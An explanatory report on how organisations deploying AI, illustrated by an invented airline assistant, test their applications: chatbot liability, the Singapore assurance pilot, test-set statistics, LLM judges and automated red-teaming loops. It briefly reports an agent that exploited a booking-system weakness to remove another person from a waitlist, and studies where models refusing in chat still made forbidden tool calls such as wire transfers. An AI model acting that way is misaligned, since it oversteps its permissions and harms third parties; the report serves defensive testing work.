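# Safety checks for organisations that deploy AI: the tools, how widely they are used, and whether they reduce harm

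## What a deployer has to check, and why testing the model does not settle it

Companies, hospitals and public bodies that use artificial intelligence mostly buy or license it. They take a language model (software trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text) from a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, connect it to their own documents and computer systems, and make the result available to staff or customers. The firm that develops and supplies the model is the provider, and the organisation that uses it in its own work or products is the deployer. Providers test their models before selling them, and some governments test them too, so a deployer might ask what is left to check.

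A deployer still has a lot to check after the model has been tested, because customers use an application built around the model. The application is the whole working system: the model, its instructions, its data sources, the tools it can operate, the screen people see and the staff around it. An invented airline, for example, has a customer assistant on its website. When a passenger types a question, the assistant searches the airline's policy documents, and the model writes an answer from the passages the search finds. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The assistant can also issue refunds through the airline's payment system, which makes it an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools. It handles 100,000 conversations a month. A provider supplies the model, but everything else belongs to the airline, and many possible failures come from those parts. The document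 folder may still contain last year's fare rules, the search may return the baggage page for a question about refunds, or the payment connection may accept any amount.

### Who answers for a wrong answer

Air Canada has already had to defend an assistant of this kind. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the ordinary price and applied within days, but got no refund. An Air Canada representative later conceded that the chatbot's reply contained "misleading words" and pointed to the link.

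In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that the airline gave it carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance cost money. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Another page of the site had the correct information, but the tribunal found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest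 and fees.

People often overstate what the ruling establishes. It binds no other court. Air Canada wanted to rely on its contract terms but never filed them, so an airline that did file them might do better. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular. But the reasoning does not depend on the technology, and lawyers elsewhere expect it to apply in other countries too. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says an English court would probably take a similar approach, but leaves open who is responsible when a third party supplied the AI. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, found no reported South African case on the point, but they too think liability would likely rest with the company that deployed the chatbot.

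Reasonable care requires the invented airline to check whether its assistant applies the rules correctly, as well as whether it can state them. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a chatbot can describe a policy correctly and still misapply it to a particular customer. The airline also has to consider the volume of conversations. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand leaves a passenger out of pocket because of a wrong answer. The rate is made up, but at 100,000 conversations a month it would mean 100 cases like Moffatt's, and about 65,000 dollars a month at Moffatt's damages if every passenger claimed. Most never would, which would save the airline money but make it less likely to notice the errors.

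### What frontier testers look for

In frontier testing, developers or outside evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, gets access to leading models before release. Its researchers study how far a model can assist a cyberattack, whether it can copy itself or evade control, and how well its safeguards resist misuse. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also covers biology and chemistry. These tests help assess whether a model could enable severe harm, or cause it through its own misbehaviour. The airline instead needs to know whether its own system makes mistakes that matter when working with its documents and passengers.

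Some tests of frontier models look beyond the model's text to what people do with it. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of its effect on people and connected systems. But the tests of effect it describes mostly concern attackers. In an uplift study, for example, researchers compare how well people complete a harmful task with and without the model. An assistant could pass every such test and still give a bereaved passenger the wrong deadline.

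| | Frontier testing | The airline's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The provider, government institutes, specialist nonprofits | The airline's staff, sometimes with a hired testing firm |
| What they test | The model, sometimes with general-purpose tools | The application: model, instructions, fare documents, refund tool, web page, staff |
| Which harms | Help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control, weak safeguards | Wrong fare rules, wrong refunds, leaks of passengers' data, abusive replies |
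| Access to the model | Full for the provider; early but often brief for outsiders | Usually only through the provider's interface, with full access to the airline's own documents, tools and records |
| What counts as a pass | No agreed mark; the provider decides whether to release | Error limits that the airline sets for each harm before it starts |
| How often | Around the release of selected new models, and sometimes afterwards | At every change to the model, instructions, documents or tools, and continuously on live conversations |

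Good test results for a model are weak evidence about how an application built on it will perform. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation on a pilot that paired deployers with testing firms, gives two reasons: context and complexity. Context matters because tolerance for error depends on the use. A hospital can accept far fewer mistakes from a clinical tool than a shop can from a customer-service chatbot, even if both run on the same model. Tolerance also varies within a single assistant. A wrong opening time for the airport lounge is a nuisance, but a wrong refund deadline can lead to a legal claim. The model's provider is in no position to set the acceptable error rate for either.

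A complex deployment has more points of failure, because each connection between the model and the deployer's data, processes and systems adds one. To refund a ticket correctly, the assistant has to find the right passage, read it properly, apply it to this passenger's ticket and send the right amount to the payment system. If each step succeeds 99 times in 100, and the failures are independent, all four succeed about 96 times in 100. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024) notes that as a document collection grows, a search becomes less likely to find all the most relevant documents, and the model may then misstate its sources or invent something that conflicts with them.

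Stanley and Lettie, of the American research organisation MITRE, sorted 52 incidents involving chatbots and similar tools into ten kinds of risk. One is the unintended commitment, where a chatbot's reply makes a deal that the deployer never meant to offer. Frontier testers have little reason to look for this. Another is false information, for which they cite New York City's public chatbot. It gave answers that conflicted with the city's own policies on basic topics and could have led people to break the law. The city added a disclaimer and began describing the launch as a test period.

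### How far test results travel

Several evaluators described the limits of their own work to NPR in September 2026 for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, called it "very difficult" to make sure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said "It's a mess" in describing how each step from testing a model to testing a system and then several agents at once adds more sources of variance.

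Reuel's point is a problem for the deployer too, because an application is one of these wider systems and is harder to test than a model. But the deployer has the advantage of testing in the setting where it will use the application, with its own documents and real passengers' questions, so it doesn't have to generalise as far from its results.

Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but that it received four. A voluntary standard for evaluators states that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Even so, Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, counts the results among the best evidence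 the industry has about its models' safety, and Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. But an airline cannot learn from this evidence how a model will handle refunds.

Studies of systems in use also suggest that good test scores do not establish whether a deployed system is safe or reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted models to sound warm. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) stayed about the same as those of more reliable models. A customer-service team that wants a friendlier assistant could easily ask for the same adjustment. *Benchmarked Yet Not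 Measured* (2026) covers 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, where systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be reliably useful. These cases are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks and found a disconnect between how useful the benchmarks should be and how useful they are in evaluating deployed systems. Five interviews is a small number, though the interviewees had some reason to defend the benchmarks.

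Buyers still have to check their own deployment when a government body tests models. According to the business magazine Raconteur, the AI Security Institute does not assess what a model will do in a specific organisation, deployment or industry, and gives no guidance on how to deploy one safely. Raconteur compares the institute to a body that sets safety standards for power tools, where the buyer remains responsible for using the tool safely. Raconteur also says the institute can supply something like a "trusted vendor" stamp, which goes further than the institute's own claims. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, wrote that its goal was not to designate any system as "safe" and that it was not responsible for companies' release decisions. It also lacked the capacity to evaluate every model, so it picked those it thought most likely to have harmful abilities. That selection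 tends to leave out small, cheap models, which may be all that an airline needs to answer questions about baggage.

### What the airline inherits, and what it cannot see

The airline does get some help with safety from its provider. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a passenger who asks the assistant how to build a weapon will probably get a refusal without the airline arranging it. Developers also monitor use of their models, publish usage policies and, with many new releases, publish a report of test results known as a system card, though NPR found that these cards can be short on detail. Usage policies bind the deployer too. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) left out commercial models because putting its harmful questions to them would have broken their terms of service. An airline should therefore read its provider's terms before testing its own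 assistant with attacks.

The most valuable safety behaviour a deployer inherits from a model is its refusal of harmful requests, and there is now some evidence on how well refusals carry over into an application. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests, each presented in matched forms as plain chat and with tools available, such as one that sends a wire transfer. Simple rules checked every tool call for forbidden actions, such as leaving an approval number blank. The main measure was the share of requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden action once the model had tools. Qwen3-14B had the worst result, at 52%. It refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat, but about 150 of those led to unsafe tool calls when it had tools. The best result, 10%, was for a model that seldom used tools at all.

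Safety reminders in the instructions cut the share from 37% to 11% for Llama-3.1-70B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. All five models are open and several are small, so a current commercial model may well do better. The rules also flagged 1 to 3% of harmless runs, so false flags account for a little of the gap. But the airline has a refund tool, and it cannot learn from a chat refusal rate what its assistant will do when a passenger pressures it for money.

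Documents can also change a model's behaviour, though the evidence is mixed. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time on its own and 7.9% of the time with documents attached, even when the documents were harmless. To separate the possible causes, Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked five open models harmful questions with no documents, with random ones, with documents on the topic that lacked the answer, and with a document that contained it. All five models were least safe when a document contained the answer and safest with random documents. With documents that were on the topic but lacked the answer, the rate of harmful answers stayed near or below its usual level in three models, rose slightly in one, and rose clearly in Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen was the third safest model without documents and the least safe with relevant ones, so a buyer who chose a model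 by its score without documents could choose wrongly. An airline's fare rules contain nothing dangerous for a model to copy, but a staff security manual left in the same folder might.

Providers usually say little about their training data, partly for fair reasons such as intellectual property and security, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The airline therefore cannot check whether the model has picked up an old version of its refund policy from the web. Coldicutt's *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, which draws on more than 300 sources, concludes that organisations buying AI tools frequently lack the information for a meaningful risk assessment. A provider that hosts the model can also change it, or the filters around it, without the airline receiving any notice. Last month's test results then no longer describe the system in use.

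However, deployers do not always use the information they could get. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build on other people's models and surveyed 86. The developers were generally aware of safety problems, but their checks were often inadequate when choosing a model, and poor documentation made this worse.

### The tools in the order in which they act

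Before release, the airline runs questions with known right answers through the whole application, and people or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another system's outputs) mark the replies. Staff or software then try to make the assistant fail, which is called red-teaming. Once passengers are using the assistant, a guardrail (a filter separate from the main model) inspects each incoming message. Stanley and Lettie suggest that some high-stakes questions should then go straight to a preapproved answer, bypassing the model. A guardrail can also inspect each reply before it is sent. Permission limits cap the refunds the assistant can issue, a human in the loop has to approve anything above the cap, and a shut-off lets staff stop the assistant altogether. Each conversation leaves a trace, a record of every step the application took. Monitoring searches the traces for errors that the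 earlier checks missed and turns them into new test questions. Outside auditors usually come last and provide assurance, which means checking the evidence from all the other tools and judging whether it shows the assistant to be safe enough for its use.

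## Testing an application before release

Before the airline can test its assistant, it has to decide which risks to test for, which metric to use for each risk, which questions to ask, and who or what will score the replies. AI Verify Foundation sets out these four choices in its report on Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot (2025). The 17 organisations in the pilot made them for applications they were using or about to launch.

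### The Singapore pilot and the guide that followed

The foundation belongs to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, and the two launched the pilot together in February 2025. The government hoped to shape future testing standards and grow the market for testing services, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (MDDI, 2025). The pilot paired the 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. Each tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or ran the application, and had to test the application as well as the model inside it. Nine applications were in full use, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. The applications included Changi Airport's public chatbot, a bank's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients,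 and an assistant for staff who investigate money laundering.

Few of them resembled the airline's assistant. Only five served customers or the public, three used a model to direct an agent's steps, and 12 had a human in the loop.

Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, because deciding what to test and how had taken much of their time. Two firms, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours.

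IMDA and the foundation did not seek access to the test results, so nobody outside each pair knows how many applications failed or whether anyone fixed them. The pilot is good evidence about how organisations test when they have a specialist's help and a few weeks, but it is no evidence about harm. Only two applications had more than one testing firm, so it is also unclear whether two testers would have reached the same verdict. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants asked for standards under which two testers of the same system would get the same outcome.

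IMDA turned the lessons into a guide. A 2025 draft covered four risks: invented or wrong answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and attacks through prompt wording. After feedback from more than 60 companies, the agency added biased decisions as a fifth risk and published version 1.0 as the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The kit is voluntary, and version 1.0 is still current for ordinary language-model applications. A separate kit for agents followed in October 2026. Singapore has also proposed an international testing standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that builds on the Starter Kit, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), though such standards usually take years to approve.

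### Which risks to test for

Inaccuracy was the most common concern in the pilot, in 15 of the 17 projects. Unsafe content and breaches of existing regulations or company rules were concerns in nine projects each. Security and the disclosure of private data were concerns in three each, probably because most of the applications served staff.

Some deployers worried about specific failures that a general-purpose test would hardly cover. CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages, feared that scammers would get it to label a fraudulent message as genuine. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves public bodies in Malaysia, was concerned about replies that offend religious or racial sensitivities.

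Several deployers started from a published list of AI risks, often one mapped to regulations, and rated each entry for their own application. Others ignored the lists at first and asked what would hurt their customers or their business. The foundation found the second approach quicker, though a firm may have to justify its choices afterwards. The deployers of both public-facing chatbots it gives as examples used this approach.

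It would suit the airline too. Its staff could list the worst outcomes in an afternoon: a wrong refund rule, a refund of the wrong amount, a reply containing another passenger's booking details, or a promise the airline never meant to make. IMDA suggests weighing each risk by severity and likelihood, and rating the likelihood higher when an application produces many outputs or acts without human review. The refund tool does both, so refund errors belong at the top of the airline's list and wrong lounge hours near the bottom.

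### Turning a risk into a number

Testers often measure accuracy with a "faithfulness" score, which compares a reply with the documents behind it. AI Verify Foundation warns that the word covers two different measurements. Some scores count a statement as faithful only if the documents support it, and others count it as faithful if the documents do not contradict it. If an airline's assistant tells a passenger that a refund will arrive within ten days, and the airline's documents give no time, only the second, looser kind of score would count the reply as faithful. The airline needs the stricter kind because it may have to honour what its assistant promises.

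Longer replies mix right and wrong statements. IMDA recommends splitting them into separate claims, by hand or with a language model, and then calculating precision (the share of the reply's claims that are right) and completeness (the share of the required claims that the reply contains). Suppose the assistant tells a bereaved passenger that a reduced fare exists, that it requires a death certificate, that the passenger must apply within 90 days, and that they can apply after travelling. If only the last claim is wrong, precision is 75%, but that claim is the one that costs the passenger money. The foundation gives the medical example of a colonoscopy summary that gets the number of polyps wrong, which may be useless however good the rest is.

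IMDA suggests that question-answering applications may favour precision over completeness, because users can ask follow-up questions. That seems too lenient for fare rules. A reply that correctly describes the bereavement fare but omits the rule against claims after travel would have perfect precision, yet a passenger who doesn't know about the rule has no reason to ask about it.

The airline also needs to measure excessive caution, because an assistant that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score. Changi Airport measured the share of refused requests that its chatbot should have answered.

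IMDA wants organisations to set the pass mark before they test, so that nobody moves it after seeing the results. For known cases of illegal content or replies about self-harm, its limit is zero failures. For other risks it suggests comparisons with human staff, similar products or the previous version. Organisations may relax a limit after testing if they have evidence for doing so and document it. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe replies. That mark doesn't predict how often an airline's chatbot would fail in ordinary use, because the prompts deliberately provoke the chatbot and most passengers don't. An overall mark can also hide the most serious failures, so Litmus's operators investigate even a single failure on high-stakes topics, whatever the total score.

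### Checking the steps as well as the answer

An application can make a mistake in an earlier step and still give a correct final answer. Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, found this out in the pilot. Its application reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory report on the tissue, extracts eight facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should come back, following American guidelines. The hospital wanted to use it at scale without a person verifying every summary. It already checked the summaries automatically with a standard open-source quality score, but was not sure that the score matched expert judgement.

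AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the testing firm, SoftServe, split the check into parts. For about 100 anonymised reports, SoftServe compared the facts the application extracted with an answer sheet from the hospital's experts. It checked the application's recommendations separately, by writing the guidelines as ordinary code that could work out the right recommendation from any set of facts. Further tests looked for contradictions, such as a size for the largest adenoma (a type of polyp) when the application had counted no adenomas. Code did the scoring, and the exercise took about 30 hours.

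Sometimes the recommendation was right although the facts were wrong. Several criteria can lead to the same recommendation, so a misread fact may not matter for one patient but matter seriously for another. A test of final recommendations alone would have counted these cases as successes. The hospital and SoftServe kept the error rates confidential, so how often this happened is unknown. They did disclose that extracting the eight facts one at a time appeared significantly more accurate than extracting them together. They also thought that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones, and mentioned 1,000 as a target.

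The airline should likewise check each step of a refund separately, from the search to the payment. Suppose the assistant misreads a travel date and refuses a refund on a ticket that was non-refundable anyway. The answer is right, but the same error would wrongly deny a refund to a passenger with a refundable ticket. Ordinary code can check whether the amount matches the rule, and probably most of what the model read from the ticket. Singapore Airlines has worked on part of this problem with IMDA and the testing firm Resaro. They developed a testing method using the airline's own document-based search assistant, according to Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*. The method combines several automatic metrics with review by people who know the subject.

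An AI agent's steps matter even when it produces the result the user wanted. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only for a booking would have passed the agent. IMDA's kit for agents, launched on 14 October 2026, therefore asks testers to examine which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made, and whether it kept to its permissions. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* lists the kit's four steps as identifying risks, designing realistic tests, analysing logs, and continuing to monitor and re-test. The airline needs this kit as well as the January kit, because its assistant can move money.

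### Where the questions come from

Finding or generating good test data was a main difficulty in 13 of the 17 projects. Five projects struggled with slow or limited access to the application's interface, and five with confidentiality and security constraints. Four could not see enough of the steps inside the application, and four struggled to get time from experts.

Ready-made benchmarks are the easiest source of test questions, but testers in the pilot seldom used them except to check public-facing applications for offensive content. *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a programme that assesses testing firms against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. In the article, Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, says many testers may simply run open-source questions or generic attacks against a client's system,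 which is "not enough". Leung sells customised tests, but the point is sound because no public benchmark contains the airline's fare rules.

Testers in the pilot mostly wrote questions specific to the application or simulated its users. In its summary, the foundation calls application-specific questions the most common approach, but its chart shows them in nine projects and simulation in ten. Seven projects used red-teaming, sometimes with software that generates attacks automatically. For a road safety chatbot, Verify AI used a language model to write questions from the original document. For Changi Airport, Guardrails AI took descriptions of typical users from the airport's staff and generated large numbers of unusual requests that those users might make.

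A model that generates test questions from the airline's policy document tends to produce questions that the document answers, in the document's own words. A passenger might instead write that their gran has died and ask if they can get some money back, without using the phrase "bereavement fare". Old chat logs and call-centre transcripts are a better source of questions, though someone has to remove personal details and write down the right answer to each one. Changi General Hospital had historical records but still needed experts to make new annotations.

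IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases where the risk is higher. The set should also include questions outside the assistant's subject, to check that it declines them.

A test set that covers every topic well will not match the mix of real conversations, so the airline has to weight the results by how common each topic is. In an invented example, 60% of conversations are about airport facilities, 30% about baggage and 10% about refunds, and the airline tests 100 questions on each. The assistant gets none, two and ten wrong, respectively. The plain average is a 4% failure rate, but weighted by real traffic it is 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.6%. At 100,000 conversations a month, that is 1,600 bad conversations, 1,000 of them about refunds.

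### How many tests are enough

Suppose the airline runs 300 tests and sees no failures. If the assistant failed in 1% of conversations, the chance of all 300 tests passing would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which for the airline is 1,000 bad conversations a month. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

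| Tests, none of which failed | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Bad conversations a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A few hundred tests, the usual number in the pilot, can reveal common failures but can't rule out uncommon ones. IMDA sets a minimum of 30 questions for a narrow topic, and an assistant that passes all 30 could still have a true failure rate of almost one in ten.

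The pilot report contains an error on this point. In a guest article, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI wrote that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 tests per risk category. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 tests is only about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000). The airline would need about 92,000 tests for 99.99% confidence. With that confidence, 10,000 tests can catch a failure that occurs 0.092% of the time, which is about nine times as common. The claim was still in the June 2025 revision, AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), and IMDA repeats it in a footnote to the Starter Kit. The correction strengthens Mohiuddin's conclusion that blind brute-force testing is impractical.

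The airline can learn more from its tests by concentrating them on the topics where mistakes would do the most harm. If refunds make up 10% of traffic, they account for 10,000 conversations a month. If the application then answers 300 refund questions without a failure, the plausible number of bad refund conversations is at most about 100 a month. With 300 questions spread over all topics, that limit would be about 1,000.

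All of this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what passengers ask. Asking thirty questions in ten wordings each gives fewer than 300 independent tests, because an assistant that misunderstands a rule will probably misunderstand it in every wording. An assistant can also give different replies to the same question. Testers in three of the pilot projects struggled to repeat their results, and IMDA advises running at least part of the test set several times.

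A difference in test results between two versions of an assistant can be due to chance. If the old version fails 12 of 300 tests and the new one fails 6, the new one has half as many failures. But even if both versions really failed 3% of the time, a gap at least that large would appear in roughly one comparison out of five. Asking both versions the same questions makes the comparison more reliable. Asking many more questions also helps, but then someone has to score thousands of replies.

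### Who or what scores the replies

Human experts are the usual standard for judging replies, but they are slow and expensive. Code is cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but a rule that searches for "90 days" will fail a reply that gives the deadline as "three months". An LLM judge is more flexible and can score thousands of replies an hour. The tester gives it the question, the reply, usually the correct answer or the relevant policy, and written instructions, such as to fail any reply that states a deadline not in the policy.

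Nearly all the pilot's projects used human reviewers, LLM judges or both. According to the text of the foundation's report, 14 projects used LLM judges, 13 used human reviewers and ten used rule-based code, while the totals in its table are 13, 14 and nine. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion. Most of the testers who used LLM judges checked them extensively against people.

IMDA warns that AI models used as judges can favour longer replies, give different verdicts on the same reply, and share the weaknesses of the systems they score. Leigh Bates of the accounting firm PwC, which sells tests of this kind, writes in a guest article in the pilot report that it is hard to audit how a judge reached its verdict, and that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the application. PwC had not seen such bias in its own assessments. IMDA also notes that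 errors by the judge sometimes cause very low test scores, which is one reason to read a sample of the failures.

How closely judge models agree with people depends heavily on what they are judging. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how models respond to users with delusions or in distress, compared three judge models with human raters using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 on safety, but only from 0.17 to 0.57 on empathy. An airline could reasonably trust a judge model more to judge whether a reply breaks a fare rule than to judge whether it is kind to a grieving passenger.

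Some results are encouraging. For *Chain of Risk* (2026), two AI judges and three people scored 80 examples of model reasoning and answers for safety. The judges' scores correlated with the people's at 0.80 for reasoning and 0.82 for answers, slightly higher than the people's scores correlated with one another (0.74 and 0.78), but the sample was small. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of safety in South Asian languages, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.64 across 3,000 replies, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers attributed many of the disagreements to borderline cases. But counting near misses as partial agreement raised kappa only to 0.67, so borderline cases probably explain only part of the disagreement.

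A judge model can also be consistently wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two judge models scored 300 replies that nine people had also scored. The people agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs, so human error is an unlikely explanation for the judges' disagreement with them. Each judge was consistent with itself, so getting the same answer from a judge twice doesn't show that the answer is right. Checking with a different judge may not show this either. As its title indicates, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that disagreement between judges varies with the criterion and the kind of harm.

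Many of the judges in these studies are smaller or older than the best models of late 2026, which would probably do better. The airline can find out how much better they would do on fare rules only by testing them.

The airline needs to measure the judge's recall, which is the share of bad replies it catches, and its specificity, which is the share of good replies it passes. Overall agreement with the experts is the wrong measure, because if 4% of replies are bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 96% of the time and catches nothing. To measure recall and specificity, experts label a set of replies as good or bad without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the airline then compares the two. The bad replies in this set must not come only from those the judge has already flagged, because recall would then be 100% whatever the judge missed.

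### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the judge flags 8% of the assistant's replies as bad, and its recall is 0.80 and its specificity 0.95. The true failure rate is then 4%. In 1,000 replies, 40 are really bad, and the judge catches 32 of them. The other 960 are good, and it wrongly flags 5% of those, which is 48. Together that makes 80 flagged replies, of which most are fine. In general:

measured rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

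Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the airline, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%, or 4,000 bad conversations a month instead of 8,000.

The formula comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and shows that the raw score can be too high or too low. The airline's raw failure rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%. The raw rate also makes progress look smaller than it is. If the airline cuts its true failure rate from 4% to 1%, the judge's figure falls only from 8% to 5.75%, because the judge still fails 5% of good replies.

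The corrected number has a wide margin of error because the airline has to estimate recall and specificity too. Suppose it judged 300 replies, and its experts had labelled 100 good and 100 bad replies to calibrate the judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% interval around 4% then runs from zero to about 11%. Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, because nearly all the replies are good. If specificity were 0.93, the same 8% would mean a true rate of 1.4%, and if it were 0.97, a true rate of 6.5%. An error in recall matters much less. If recall were 0.70 instead of 0.80, the true rate would rise only to 4.6%. So the airline should spend most of its experts' time labelling good replies. With 3,000 judged replies, 1,000 labelled good ones and the same 100 bad ones, the interval narrows to about 2% to 6%.

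The formula can estimate a true rate below zero, for example when the judge flags 3% of replies and its specificity is estimated at 0.95. Lee and colleagues set such values to zero, but a result well below zero also suggests that the specificity estimate is wrong or out of date.

A bigger problem is that the correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new replies as on the labelled ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two models answering exam questions in mathematics and biology and two others judging the answers. Fiedler scored each judge by recall plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In mathematics, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.40 on one model's answers and 0.52 on the other's. In biology it scored 0.09 and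 0.38, and the lower figure was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. When Fiedler measured the judge's errors on one model and used them to correct the scores of both, the worse model came out ahead in one comparison, with high statistical confidence. In simulations with a weak judge, a large enough mismatch in error rates made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one.

The airline's measurements of recall and specificity on last year's model may therefore not hold for this year's model or for a new topic. Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, worked better. Experts label a random sample of the new replies, and the airline adjusts the failure rate they find by part of the difference between the judge's rate on all the replies and its rate on the sample. If experts find 4% bad, and the judge flags 7% of the sample but 8% of all the replies, an adjustment of half the difference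 gives 4.5%. Lee and colleagues object that such methods go wrong when the mix of labelled replies differs from the mix under test. The airline can largely avoid that by drawing the sample at random from the same batch of replies, but it will need fresh labels every time it changes the model.

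## Automated attack testing

Some passengers will try to make the airline's assistant fail, for example by getting it to give a refund that the fare rules forbid or to reveal a stranger's booking. Old chat logs contain few such attempts, so the airline has to invent them. Writing them by hand is slow, and software now does much of this work.

### How the loop works

Red-teaming tools usually use language models to write attacks and judge the results. A generator writes a hostile or odd message, the tool sends it to the application being tested, and a grader decides from the reply whether the attack succeeded. According to *Architecture*, part of the documentation for the popular open-source tool Promptfoo, the generator uses the results of earlier attempts to write a follow-up. The loop stops when an attack works or the tool reaches its limit on attempts.

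Promptfoo's generator uses "plugins" to choose which weakness to look for, such as leaks of personal data, and "strategies" to choose how to deliver the attack, for example in one message or over a long conversation. The user describes what the application is for, who uses it and what it can reach, and can add company rules. A sample rule in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* would suit the airline. It forbids refunds outside the published window without a manager-approved code. The generator then writes messages meant to get a refund that breaks the rule. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications* estimates that writing the tests takes about five minutes and running them about fifteen.

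The grader also needs the company's rules. In one of Promptfoo's samples, the reply "I've booked your flight" counts as a failure because that application isn't allowed to book anything. The airline's assistant can issue some refunds, but the grader may mark correct refunds as failures unless someone gives it examples of permitted ones.

When an attack succeeds, the airline fixes the weakness, often by adding a filter. It keeps the attack as a regression test, which staff rerun after each change to see whether the fault has returned. Promptfoo can add past failures to the next run automatically. The airline still needs new attacks, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends repeating the whole exercise, especially when the application's structure changes.

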